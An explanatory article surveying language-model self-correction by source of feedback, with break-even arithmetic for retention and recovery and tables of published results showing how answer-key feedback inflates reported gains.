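# Classifying language-model self-correction by the source of feedback: oracle, intrinsic, external knowledge and external tools

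## The correction loop and why the source of feedback matters

A language model "self-corrects" when it answers a question, receives or writes feedback on the answer, and then answers again. This happens at inference time, while the model is in use and its weights stay fixed. The idea is appealing because people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to avoid one. If the same were true of language models, a few extra model calls would make their answers more accurate.

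Self-correction results published in 2023 were inconsistent. Kim, Baldi and McAleer reported that a review-and-revise procedure raised accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then ran two versions of the procedure on GPT-3.5. In one, the experimenters compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. In the other, it fell to 74.7%.

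### Three stages

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), divides the correction loop into an initial answer, feedback and a revision. One of the transcripts that Huang and colleagues printed shows all three. GPT-3.5 had to work out how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. Its initial answer was $75, which is right, since sixty yogurts make fifteen packs. For feedback, the experimenters told the model, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model claimed to have found one. It again calculated that the yogurt costs $2.50 a day, but then multiplied by the fifteen packs instead of the thirty days. Given the question, its first answer and this critique, the model revised its answer to $37.50.

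The same prompts also led GPT-3.5 to correct a wrong answer, from $18 to $24, on a question about party bags. In both transcripts, the critique began by stating that there was a mistake, but only the original party-bag answer contained one.

Designs vary around this core. Some systems write out a critique, as here, while others go straight from the initial answer to a new one. Most give feedback on a complete answer, but some give it on each reasoning step as the model produces it, to keep early errors from affecting later steps. One model can fill every role, or a second model can write the critique. Much of the work with two models uses a small, specially trained model to correct a large commercial one. In multi-agent debate, several models of similar ability criticise each other's answers. The feedback may be a score alone or a paragraph of prose. Self-consistency, which samples several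 independent answers and takes the most common, falls outside the definition because no step revises anything, but it is an obvious alternative because it also uses extra model calls.

### Four sources of feedback

These design choices matter less than where the feedback comes from, because the source determines what new information reaches the revision step.

Oracle feedback comes from the ground-truth answer or the benchmark's grader. In the yogurt case, the loop would stop at $75 because that answer matches the key, which a real user would not have.

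In intrinsic self-correction, a model judges and revises its own answer using no information beyond the original question. The yogurt transcript is an example.

External knowledge is text that the system retrieves from a search engine, an encyclopedia or another collection to check the answer. It can confirm where a politician was born, but it is of little use for calculating the price of sixty yogurts.

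An external tool is a program whose output depends on the answer, such as a code interpreter, a test suite or a proof checker. How much it helps depends on what it checks. For example, a calculator would have confirmed that 2.50 × 15 is 37.50, but not that this was the right calculation for the problem.

### How the sorting arose

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, August 2023) was an early attempt to organize correction methods. It compares the process to medicine, with the language model as patient, a critic model as doctor and a refining model as the treatment. Besides the loop described above, the survey covers methods that use feedback to change a model's weights during training. It divides automated feedback by source into self-feedback, which comes from the model itself, and external feedback, which comes from other trained models, tools, knowledge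 sources or evaluation metrics.

That distinction left no obvious place for feedback based on the correct answers. Pan and colleagues gave Reflexion, a method by Shinn and colleagues in which a model writes reflections on its failed attempts, as one example of self-feedback. Two months later, Huang and colleagues pointed out that Reflexion had used ground-truth labels to guide the correction. They called correction without any external or human feedback "intrinsic self-correction" and reported oracle results separately. Kamoi and colleagues later distinguished between Reflexion's own experiments. The coding and game experiments took feedback from an interpreter and from the game environments, while the question-answering experiment compared answers with the ground truth. A category therefore has to apply to an individual experiment, because applying it to a whole method or paper will mislead.

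Kamoi and colleagues also classify setups by whether they are realistic, meaning that someone could run them in an actual application, and whether they are fair, meaning that the model could use the same resources for its initial answer as for the correction. These distinctions are independent of the source of feedback. For example, a setup that uses a search engine only for correction is realistic but unfair, because the model could have searched before answering. Some of their source classifications are debatable. They count human feedback and stronger models as oracle information, along with the answer key, although a user can comment on an answer without knowing the solution.

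### Retention, recovery and the break-even point

Some bookkeeping shows how the source of feedback turns into a gain or a loss. Let A be the initial accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right before any feedback. Two further numbers describe what revision does. The retention rate is the share of right initial answers that revision leaves right, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong initial answers that it makes right. Every right answer at the end was either right at the start and survived, or wrong at the start and recovered. So:

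new accuracy = A × retention + (1 − A) × recovery

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived this formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where they called retention the "confidence level" and recovery the "critique score". The terms used here appear in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026). The formula holds exactly for any model or task once the before-and-after results are known.

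Subtracting A from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − A) × recovery − A × (1 − retention)

The first term is what revision gains and the second is what it loses. Revision pays only if the first is larger, which rearranges to:

recovery ÷ (1 − retention) > A ÷ (1 − A)

A model that starts at 95% accuracy would get worse if it kept 96% of its right answers and repaired 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 questions, it would lose 3.8 of its 95 right answers and repair 1.5 of its five wrong ones, so its accuracy would drop to 92.7%. To break even, it would have to repair 76% of its errors.

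The formula also accounts for the conflicting results of 2023. A loop that stops whenever the answer matches the answer key has a retention rate of exactly 1, so the loss term is zero and accuracy cannot fall, however poor the model's judgement. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applied this to the GPT-4 results reported by Huang and colleagues. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 went from 191 right to 195 with the key, so it must have repaired exactly four of its nine errors and broken nothing. Without the key, it fell to 183 after one round. That drop is consistent with anything from no repairs and eight broken answers to nine repairs and seventeen broken answers. Many papers report only accuracy before and after correction, which is not enough to determine the two rates.

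### Why a high starting accuracy makes a gain harder

The right-hand side of the break-even condition, A ÷ (1 − A), grows quickly as A approaches 1. Reitich notes that it is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a procedure that breaks more than one in nineteen right answers lowers accuracy overall, even if it repairs every error. The table keeps retention at 0.96 and recovery at 0.30 and varies only the starting accuracy.

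| Initial accuracy | Points lost | Points gained | Net change | Recovery needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 15.0 | +13.0 | 4% |
| 75% | 3.0 | 7.5 | +4.5 | 12% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 36% |
| 95% | 3.8 | 1.5 | −2.3 | 76% |
| 99% | 4.0 | 0.3 | −3.7 | impossible |

Revision goes from raising accuracy to lowering it when initial accuracy passes recovery ÷ (recovery + 1 − retention), which for these rates is about 88%. If the rates stayed constant from round to round, repeated revision would move every model towards that figure, raising the accuracy of weak models and lowering that of strong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses that assumption to derive an upper bound for many rounds of correction, and reports that measured rates support it. The assumption is still strong, because the errors that survive one round are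 presumably harder to correct. Tao and colleagues ran up to five rounds on a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark and found almost no further gain after the first.

Measured results show the same effect of starting accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked 29 open-weight models through one round of intrinsic revision. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the 70B model. Yet the 8B model gained 25.5 percentage points and the 70B model lost 1.1, because the 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy and the 70B model at 89.3%.

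The starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low, though, since Yang and colleagues measured the older Llama-3-8B at 71.0% on the same benchmark. The prompt or the answer format may well have lowered the initial score, in which case a better first prompt could have produced part of the 25-point gain without any revision.

Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo on the same benchmark, GSM8K, with the same procedure. Llama-3-8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers but repaired only 23.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. With Llama-3-8B's rates, it would have fallen further, to about 88.7%. A model that starts with high accuracy can still improve. Qwen-Max rose from 96.1% to 96.4% even though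 it repaired only 11.5% of its wrong answers, because it kept 99.9% of its right ones.

The errors that strong models still make may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors. The measurements from Yang and colleagues support this only in part. Recovery on GSM8K was lower for the large Qwen2.5 than for the small one (7.5% against 14.5%), but slightly higher for the large Llama 3 than for the small one (48.1% against 44.9%). The model family seems to matter at least as much as strength. The base-rate effect follows from arithmetic alone, whether or not strong models' errors are harder to fix.

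### What the source changes

Recovery and retention tend to trade off, which makes it hard to improve both with a better prompt. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a more critical review prompt, its average recovery over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, while retention fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered recovery and raised retention. Instructions like these make a model more or less likely to change its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Raising both rates together requires something that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and outside information is the most direct way to supply it.

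*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much outside information can help. It tested two methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three hard question sets. CoVe, an intrinsic method, has the model check the parts of its own answer, while RARR checks the answer against web search results. CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. RARR corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. The paper judges both methods effective, which may be true on hard questions. But if the same rates held for a model that starts at 90% accuracy, the formula gives a loss of 2.7 points with CoVe and a gain of 0.7 with RARR.

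Those projections are only illustrative, because the rates come from a particular setup and may not carry over to easier questions. Reitich shows how much the rates can vary. When Llama 3.2 re-solved 500 arithmetic problems with a worked solution from a Mistral model in view, it corrected 32 wrong answers and changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and made 10 wrong. The comparison between CoVe and RARR also varies by question set. RARR's advantage in recovery came entirely from AQUA, a set of algebra problems, where a web search seems least likely to help. Its advantage in retention held on all three sets, and retention matters more for a model that is usually right to begin with.

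## Oracle feedback: when the correct answer enters the loop

Every benchmark needs an answer key for final scoring, but experimenters can also use the key in three other ways when testing self-correction. They can use it to decide when to stop, so that the model revises only its wrong answers. They can use it to give feedback, by telling the model that its answer is incorrect. They can also use it to score more leniently, counting a question as solved if any one of several attempts is right. Published experiments combine these uses differently, and the meaning of a reported gain depends on the combination.

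### RCI: the key decides when to stop

Kim, Baldi and McAleer named their review-and-revise procedure RCI because the model "recursively criticizes and improves" its output. They designed it for agents that carry out tasks on a computer, but also tested it on question answering. On a GSM8K problem, the model first writes an answer, and the experimenters compare it with the answer key. If the two match, they accept the answer; otherwise, they ask the model to find problems with the answer and then try again. They repeat this process until an answer matches or they reach the limit on rounds.

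The prompts contain neither the answer key nor a verdict, but the key still affects what they imply. An instruction to find problems with an answer implies that there are some, which is always true when the key filters out right answers. Without the filter, the model gets the same instruction for right answers too and looks for faults that are not there, as GPT-3.5 did with the yogurt. Removing the key therefore leaves right answers unprotected and takes away an accurate hint that the current answer is wrong.

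Huang and colleagues ran this kind of loop on two models, with at most two rounds of correction. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory. The last column of the table below can be calculated from the two accuracies, because the labels keep every right answer from being changed.

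| Model | Benchmark | Questions | Initial accuracy | Accuracy with labels | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 1,319 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 1,221 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 100 | 26.0% | 29.0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 200 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 200 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 100 | 49.0% | 59.0% | 20% |

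With labels, all six scores rose, whereas without them all six were lower after two rounds than at the start. The HotpotQA figures are based on very few questions, and GPT-3.5's gain there is only three more correct answers.

### Why the score cannot fall

With a label-based stopping rule, the model never revises a correct answer. Retention is therefore 1, and the change in accuracy reduces to (1 − A) × recovery, which cannot be negative.

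The same reasoning covers any number of rounds. Let r₁ be the share of wrong initial answers that the first round repairs, r₂ the share of the remaining wrong answers that the second round repairs, and so on. An answer leaves the loop as soon as it is right, so each round can only shrink the pool of errors:

accuracy after k rounds = 1 − (1 − A) × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ)

The stopping rule and the lenient scoring rule give the same score for the same attempts. A loop that stops when an attempt matches the answer key ends with a right answer if and only if one of the attempts was right. Letting the model continue and crediting any right attempt gives credit in the same cases. A paper can therefore report an oracle result even if it keeps the key out of its prompts and stopping rule.

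### What guessing would score

If accuracy cannot fall, a rise is weak evidence of correction. A better test is whether the model beats a procedure that involves no reasoning. The following calculation is not from any of the papers, but it needs only their published starting scores.

Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. A simple baseline keeps the model's initial answer and the label-based stopping rule, but replaces the revision step with a random guess among the options not yet tried. A wrong initial answer leaves four options, so the first guess is correct with probability 1/4. If it is wrong, the second is correct with probability 1/3. The chance that both guesses are wrong is 3/4 × 2/3, or one half, so two rounds of guessing would correct half of the initial errors on average. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%.

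GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, a gain of 13.9 points, but guessing would have produced 12.1 of those points. The remaining 1.8 points are probably a real improvement, since GPT-3.5 corrected about 170 of its 295 errors and guessing would correct about 148, give or take nine. GPT-4 reached only 85.5%, well below the guessing score, because it corrected seven of its 36 errors and guessing would correct 18 on average.

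That comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. The guesser rules out options that were already wrong, while the RCI prompts only hint that an answer was wrong, so a model that is confident in its first answer can repeat it. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to keep its answers more than GPT-3.5. But even a guesser that picks at random from all five options every time would correct 36% of errors in two rounds, which would put GPT-4 at 88.5%. Four rounds of guessing without repeats would bring any model to 100%.

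GSM8K answers are numbers, so blind guessing would almost never succeed. The natural baseline is to ask the question again, without any critique, until the answer matches the key. Both models ran at temperature 1, where repeated answers to the same question vary, so some new attempts would have been correct without a critique. The oracle results don't include this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 35% and 44% repaired on GSM8K came from the critiques and how much from the extra attempts.

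### Reflexion: the key writes part of the feedback

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave the answer key a larger role in its HotpotQA experiment, using it both to choose which questions to retry and to tell the model whether its answer was correct.

In one version, the model alternates between written reasoning and Wikipedia searches until it gives an answer. A program then checks whether the answer exactly matches the answer key and adds a line to the record of the attempt, such as "Answer is INCORRECT". If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record, including the program's result, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently. The system stores up to three of these reflections and includes them in the prompt for the next attempt. It retries only failed questions and stops retrying a question after three failures in a row.

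Another version skips the search and gives the model the passages that the benchmark's creators selected as relevant to each question. These passages are also privileged information, but the model has them from its first attempt onward, so they raise the starting score rather than the gain from self-correction.

On 100 questions, GPT-4 improved from 39% to 51% when it searched and from 68% to 80% when it was given the passages. An older model, text-davinci-003, had the largest gain, from 30% to 55%, when it searched. Shinn and colleagues describe the agent as correcting its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". This is accurate in that no prompt contains the answer, but the answer is still used to judge every attempt.

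The fewer plausible answers a question has, the more a verdict of "incorrect" reveals about the right one. One of the printed examples asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model first counted six bands for Craig and seven for Doherty, answered "Pete Doherty", and was told this was incorrect. On its second attempt it counted seven for each but concluded, "So Jonny Craig has been a member of more bands." The grader marked this correct. The equal counts do not support that answer, but the first verdict had already ruled out the only other candidate.

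In another example, the question is about an actor who appeared in the film *Grown-Ups* and is best known for a role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. The model had to name that role. It first looked up Gorden Kaye, the star of the sitcom, and gave his role, which was wrong. On the second attempt, it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in both productions, and got the answer right. Yet in the reflection printed with these attempts, the model recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which it had done in the failed attempt, so it found the right answer without correctly diagnosing its mistake.

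There is better evidence that the reflections have an effect. When Shinn and colleagues let the model retry without them, it solved none of the questions it had failed at first. In a separate comparison with the passages supplied, they first added the most recent attempt to the prompt and then a written reflection, which improved the result by another eight percentage points. So the reflections seem to help a model use a failure signal. These experiments cannot show whether the model would have detected its failures on its own, because the grader always identified them.

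### One bit of help

Tao and colleagues designed an experiment in which the answer key enters only through the feedback text. They gave five models a multiple-choice task, MalAlgoQA. Each item has a mathematics question, a selected answer that may be wrong, and four rationales, and the model must pick the rationale that leads to the selected answer. After the first response, the experimenters gave the model one bit of information per question by telling it either that its answer was incorrect and it should reconsider, or that its answer was correct and it should "confirm or reconsider".

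The models could revise right answers as well as wrong ones, so the retention rate could fall below 100%. It ranged from 97% to 99.9%. When told that an answer was right, the models nearly always kept it, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 2.7% of its right answers.

Repair was much less reliable. With the original choice ruled out, three rationales remained, so random guessing would fix 33.3% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o fixed 33.4%, about the same as guessing, while Mistral Large fixed 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025.

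Tao and colleagues interpret these figures as genuine correction in the strongest models and limited correction in the weaker ones. The claim about the weaker models is well supported. Mistral Large got about 177 of the 709 questions wrong and corrected about 30 of them, while guessing would have corrected 59. The claim about the strongest models has less support. DeepSeek-R1 started at 94.8% accuracy, which left about 37 wrong answers, and it corrected three more of them than guessing would have. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's responses but does not add any questions.

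A recovery rate below the guessing rate has at least two possible explanations. One is that models often keep an answer after being told it is wrong. Tao and colleagues suggest that a binary signal is often too weak to change a confident wrong answer. The other is that models do not rate the remaining options as equally plausible. On the questions a model gets wrong, these ratings are misleading, so its second choice may well be wrong too, whereas random guessing does not have this bias.

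All three models had lower overall accuracy than a rule that keeps every answer the oracle approves and otherwise guesses among the other three options. Starting from each model's first answers, this rule would have scored 83.3% for Mistral Large, 88.6% for Claude and 86.7% for GPT-4o. The models scored 77.6%, 87.2% and 86.5%. All three did better than when they revised without the oracle's verdict, but much of that improvement came from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones.

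### Frontier models with and without verdicts

These experiments mostly involve short questions and one or two revisions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks and gave them much longer to keep trying. The work comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The study covers six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

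Each model ran every task ten times, five with oracle feedback and five without. In each run, it could submit up to 999 answers, with a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark. After each submission, the model was prompted to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In the runs without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. In the oracle runs, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct submission. To prevent endless repetition, another model stopped the run if it found three or more equivalent submissions in a row.

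The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many disciplines), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), HealthBench (medical conversations, scored against physicians' criteria) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with unlimited submissions could find the answer by guessing. The table shows the gain from the first submission to the best level reached, averaged over the six models. The last column shows whether verdicts had a statistically significant effect on the chance of ever submitting a correct answer.

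| Benchmark | Gain with verdicts (points) | Gain without (points) | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | yes |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | no |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | no |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | no |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models scored about 24% on their first submission and reached roughly 50% with verdicts and 33% without. The way the runs ended suggests that verdicts helped by giving the models a reason to try other answers. Without verdicts, 98% of runs on this benchmark stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer. Successful oracle runs also took slightly more submissions to reach a right answer than successful runs without feedback.

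The effect on SWE-Bench Pro was smaller, and it shrank further for newer models. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so the lack of a significant effect there is weak evidence of no effect. On TerminalBench, verdicts mainly reduced the number of submissions needed. The models achieved 90% of their total gain by the fifth submission with verdicts and by the fourteenth without them.

In both conditions, McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, and for HealthBench they took the highest-scoring one. The runs without feedback therefore used the answer key in scoring, though not in the prompts or the stopping rule, and the gain could not have been negative with or without verdicts. For this reason, the runs without feedback don't qualify as intrinsic self-correction, and their gains don't prove that recent models can do it. A user who receives twelve different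 answers still needs a way to identify the right one.

McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro they report no drop, because models that found a correct solution stayed with it. That can only apply to the last submission, since the first was 12.7 points below the best. The SWE-Bench Pro result is the study's most encouraging for self-correction, because the models ended up with the better answer without feedback on which one it was.

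Another problem with HealthBench is noisy grading. A small language model graded the responses, and its scores typically differed by 0.24 from those of two stronger graders, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues found no systematic bias in either direction and argue that the errors cancel out on average. That is true for a single submission, but the highest of several noisy scores is biased upwards, so some of the HealthBench gain may be due to lucky grading. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect submissions in a check.

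McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most appropriate where a checker exists, as with code that can be run or proofs that a program can verify, and less appropriate for open-ended expert questions. By that standard, the largest effect in the table is on the benchmark where users are least likely to be able to tell the model whether its answer is correct. Software developers often have tests to run, although a benchmark's hidden test suite is itself a kind of answer key.

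### What oracle runs can legitimately measure

An oracle result doesn't show what a user would get, but it is still informative, for example as an upper bound. Any method of choosing among several attempts at a question, whether the model's own judgement, a vote or a second model acting as referee, can succeed only if at least one attempt is correct. None of these methods can therefore exceed the any-correct score, which is the share of questions with at least one correct attempt.

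Oracle feedback is most informative when it produces only a small gain. When GPT-3.5 revised its HotpotQA answers, using the correct answers to decide when to stop raised accuracy by three percentage points. Better self-judgement could not have made that revision procedure worthwhile, so the revisions themselves had to improve first. A large gain is harder to interpret, especially on multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing can also produce one.

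The ceiling also applies only to attempts already made. On Humanity's Last Exam, always picking the correct answer when it appeared among the submissions made without feedback would have scored about 33%. Telling the models when they were wrong changed their next submissions and raised that figure to about 50%. Feedback with more information than right or wrong, such as an error message or a relevant document, could in principle raise it further.

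The other legitimate use is to separate error detection from error repair. A model may fail to improve its answers because it doesn't notice its mistakes or because it can't fix them. Telling the model whether its answer is correct removes the first problem, so any remaining failure is a failure of repair. Tao and colleagues could make this distinction because they also measured revision without the verdict. In that condition on MalAlgoQA, the five models changed wrong answers three to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors, but their accuracy hardly changed. With the oracle's verdict, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B still left about five in six of their errors uncorrected. For those two models on that task, a better error detector would mainly have kept them from changing correct answers.

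## Intrinsic self-correction: the model judging itself

Much of the benefit of an answer key in a correction loop comes from stopping the model from changing answers that are already right. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has no answer key and must decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Experimenters score the final answer, so a right answer that the model later replaces with a wrong one counts as wrong.

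### Prompts for critique and revision

Critique prompts vary a good deal in wording. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) told the critic not to assume the answer was right or wrong, to flag only specific errors of fact or logic, and to reply "No errors found." if it found none.

A prompt can also make the initial answer the default. For one group of GSM8K runs, Zhang told models to keep the answer unless they could identify a concrete contradiction. OLMo-3-7B then got the same 533 of 1,319 answers right before and after revision. It corrected no wrong answers, so its perfect retention rate brought no gain in accuracy.

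Zhang tested five review instructions on 11 models' initial BoolQ answers, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, and fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it.

### The 2023 results without labels

Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without labels, again for up to two rounds. They added GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B and tested them on random samples of 200 questions per benchmark.

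| Model | Benchmark | Initial accuracy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
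| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its initial answer 74.7% of the time. It changed about 334 answers and ended up with about 16 fewer correct ones. The rest of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

The drop on CommonSenseQA was much larger. GPT-3.5 went from about 926 right answers to 465 after one round, so it must have changed at least 460 answers, half of those it had right, to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions' wrong options, which often seem relevant. A model told to find problems with its answer can easily find a plausible alternative.

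A leading prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 received a neutral one: "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." Llama 2 still lost more than 25 points on both benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also tried two other wordings on these models. When told to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.0% on GSM8K and 83.5% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds, each one question below its starting score. With the same wording, Llama 2 fell from 64.0% to 24.0% on CommonSenseQA in a single round, its worst result with any prompt.

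The evidence of harm is therefore strong for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama 2, but weak for GPT-4 Turbo, where the best prompt made practically no difference. None of the combinations produced a gain, which is the basis for "cannot" in the paper's title. But Yang and colleagues later measured a seven-point gain for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, so "cannot" was too strong as a general statement. Zhang's larger survey also found mixed results. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. It did so in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations.

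### Splitting an answer into claims

"Is this answer right?" may simply be a bad question to ask a model. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced it with narrower ones. Their method, CoVe, has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
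3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

In the paper's main example, the model's draft answer includes Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. The model then generates a question about where Clinton was born, answers it with "Chicago", and leaves her out of the final list.

What the model sees in the third step affects the results. In the joint version, it writes and answers the questions together with the draft still in view, so it can repeat the draft's mistakes. In the two-step version, the model answers without seeing the draft. The factored version also puts each question in a separate prompt, so the answers cannot influence each other. "Factor and revise" then adds a step that compares each answer with the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these versions on Llama 65B, a model from early 2023.

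| Method | Lists of people (precision) | MultiSpanQA (F1) | Biographies (supported facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 0.17 | 0.39 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.46 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.36 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.48 | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Precision is the share of listed names that are correct. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gives. Each MultiSpanQA question has several short answers, which the model had to give from memory.

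The method works because the model can correctly answer questions about facts it gets wrong in its drafts. Only about 17% of the names in its initial lists were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. It can probably retrieve a given politician's birthplace more easily than it can list politicians born in Boston. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions on a harder set of lists, with a precision of 0.22 compared with 0.19. In the ChatGPT examples that Dhuliawala and colleagues collected, the model tended to confirm the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

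On the list questions, most of the improvement came from deletion. The two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per question by about three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies kept more of their correct content. Multiplying the average number of facts by the share supported gives roughly 9.3 supported facts before and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell by half, from 7.3 to 3.5. MultiSpanQA is the clearest case of repair, because recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46, so the final answers contained correct items that the drafts had missed.

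### Satisfiability: where checking is cheap

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model could check its answer more easily than it could produce it. Boolean satisfiability is the textbook case. The solver gets a list of clauses, such as "a is true or b is false", and has to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy all of them. Finding these values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the clauses to see whether each one holds.

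They gave five models 234 satisfiable formulas, questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In the table, the first line for each benchmark gives accuracy before and after revision. The second gives the percentages of all questions whose answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

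| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| repaired / broken | 32.5 / 2.1 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| repaired / broken | 12.7 / 4.1 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |
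| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| repaired / broken | 8.5 / 9.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 4.0 / 2.9 |
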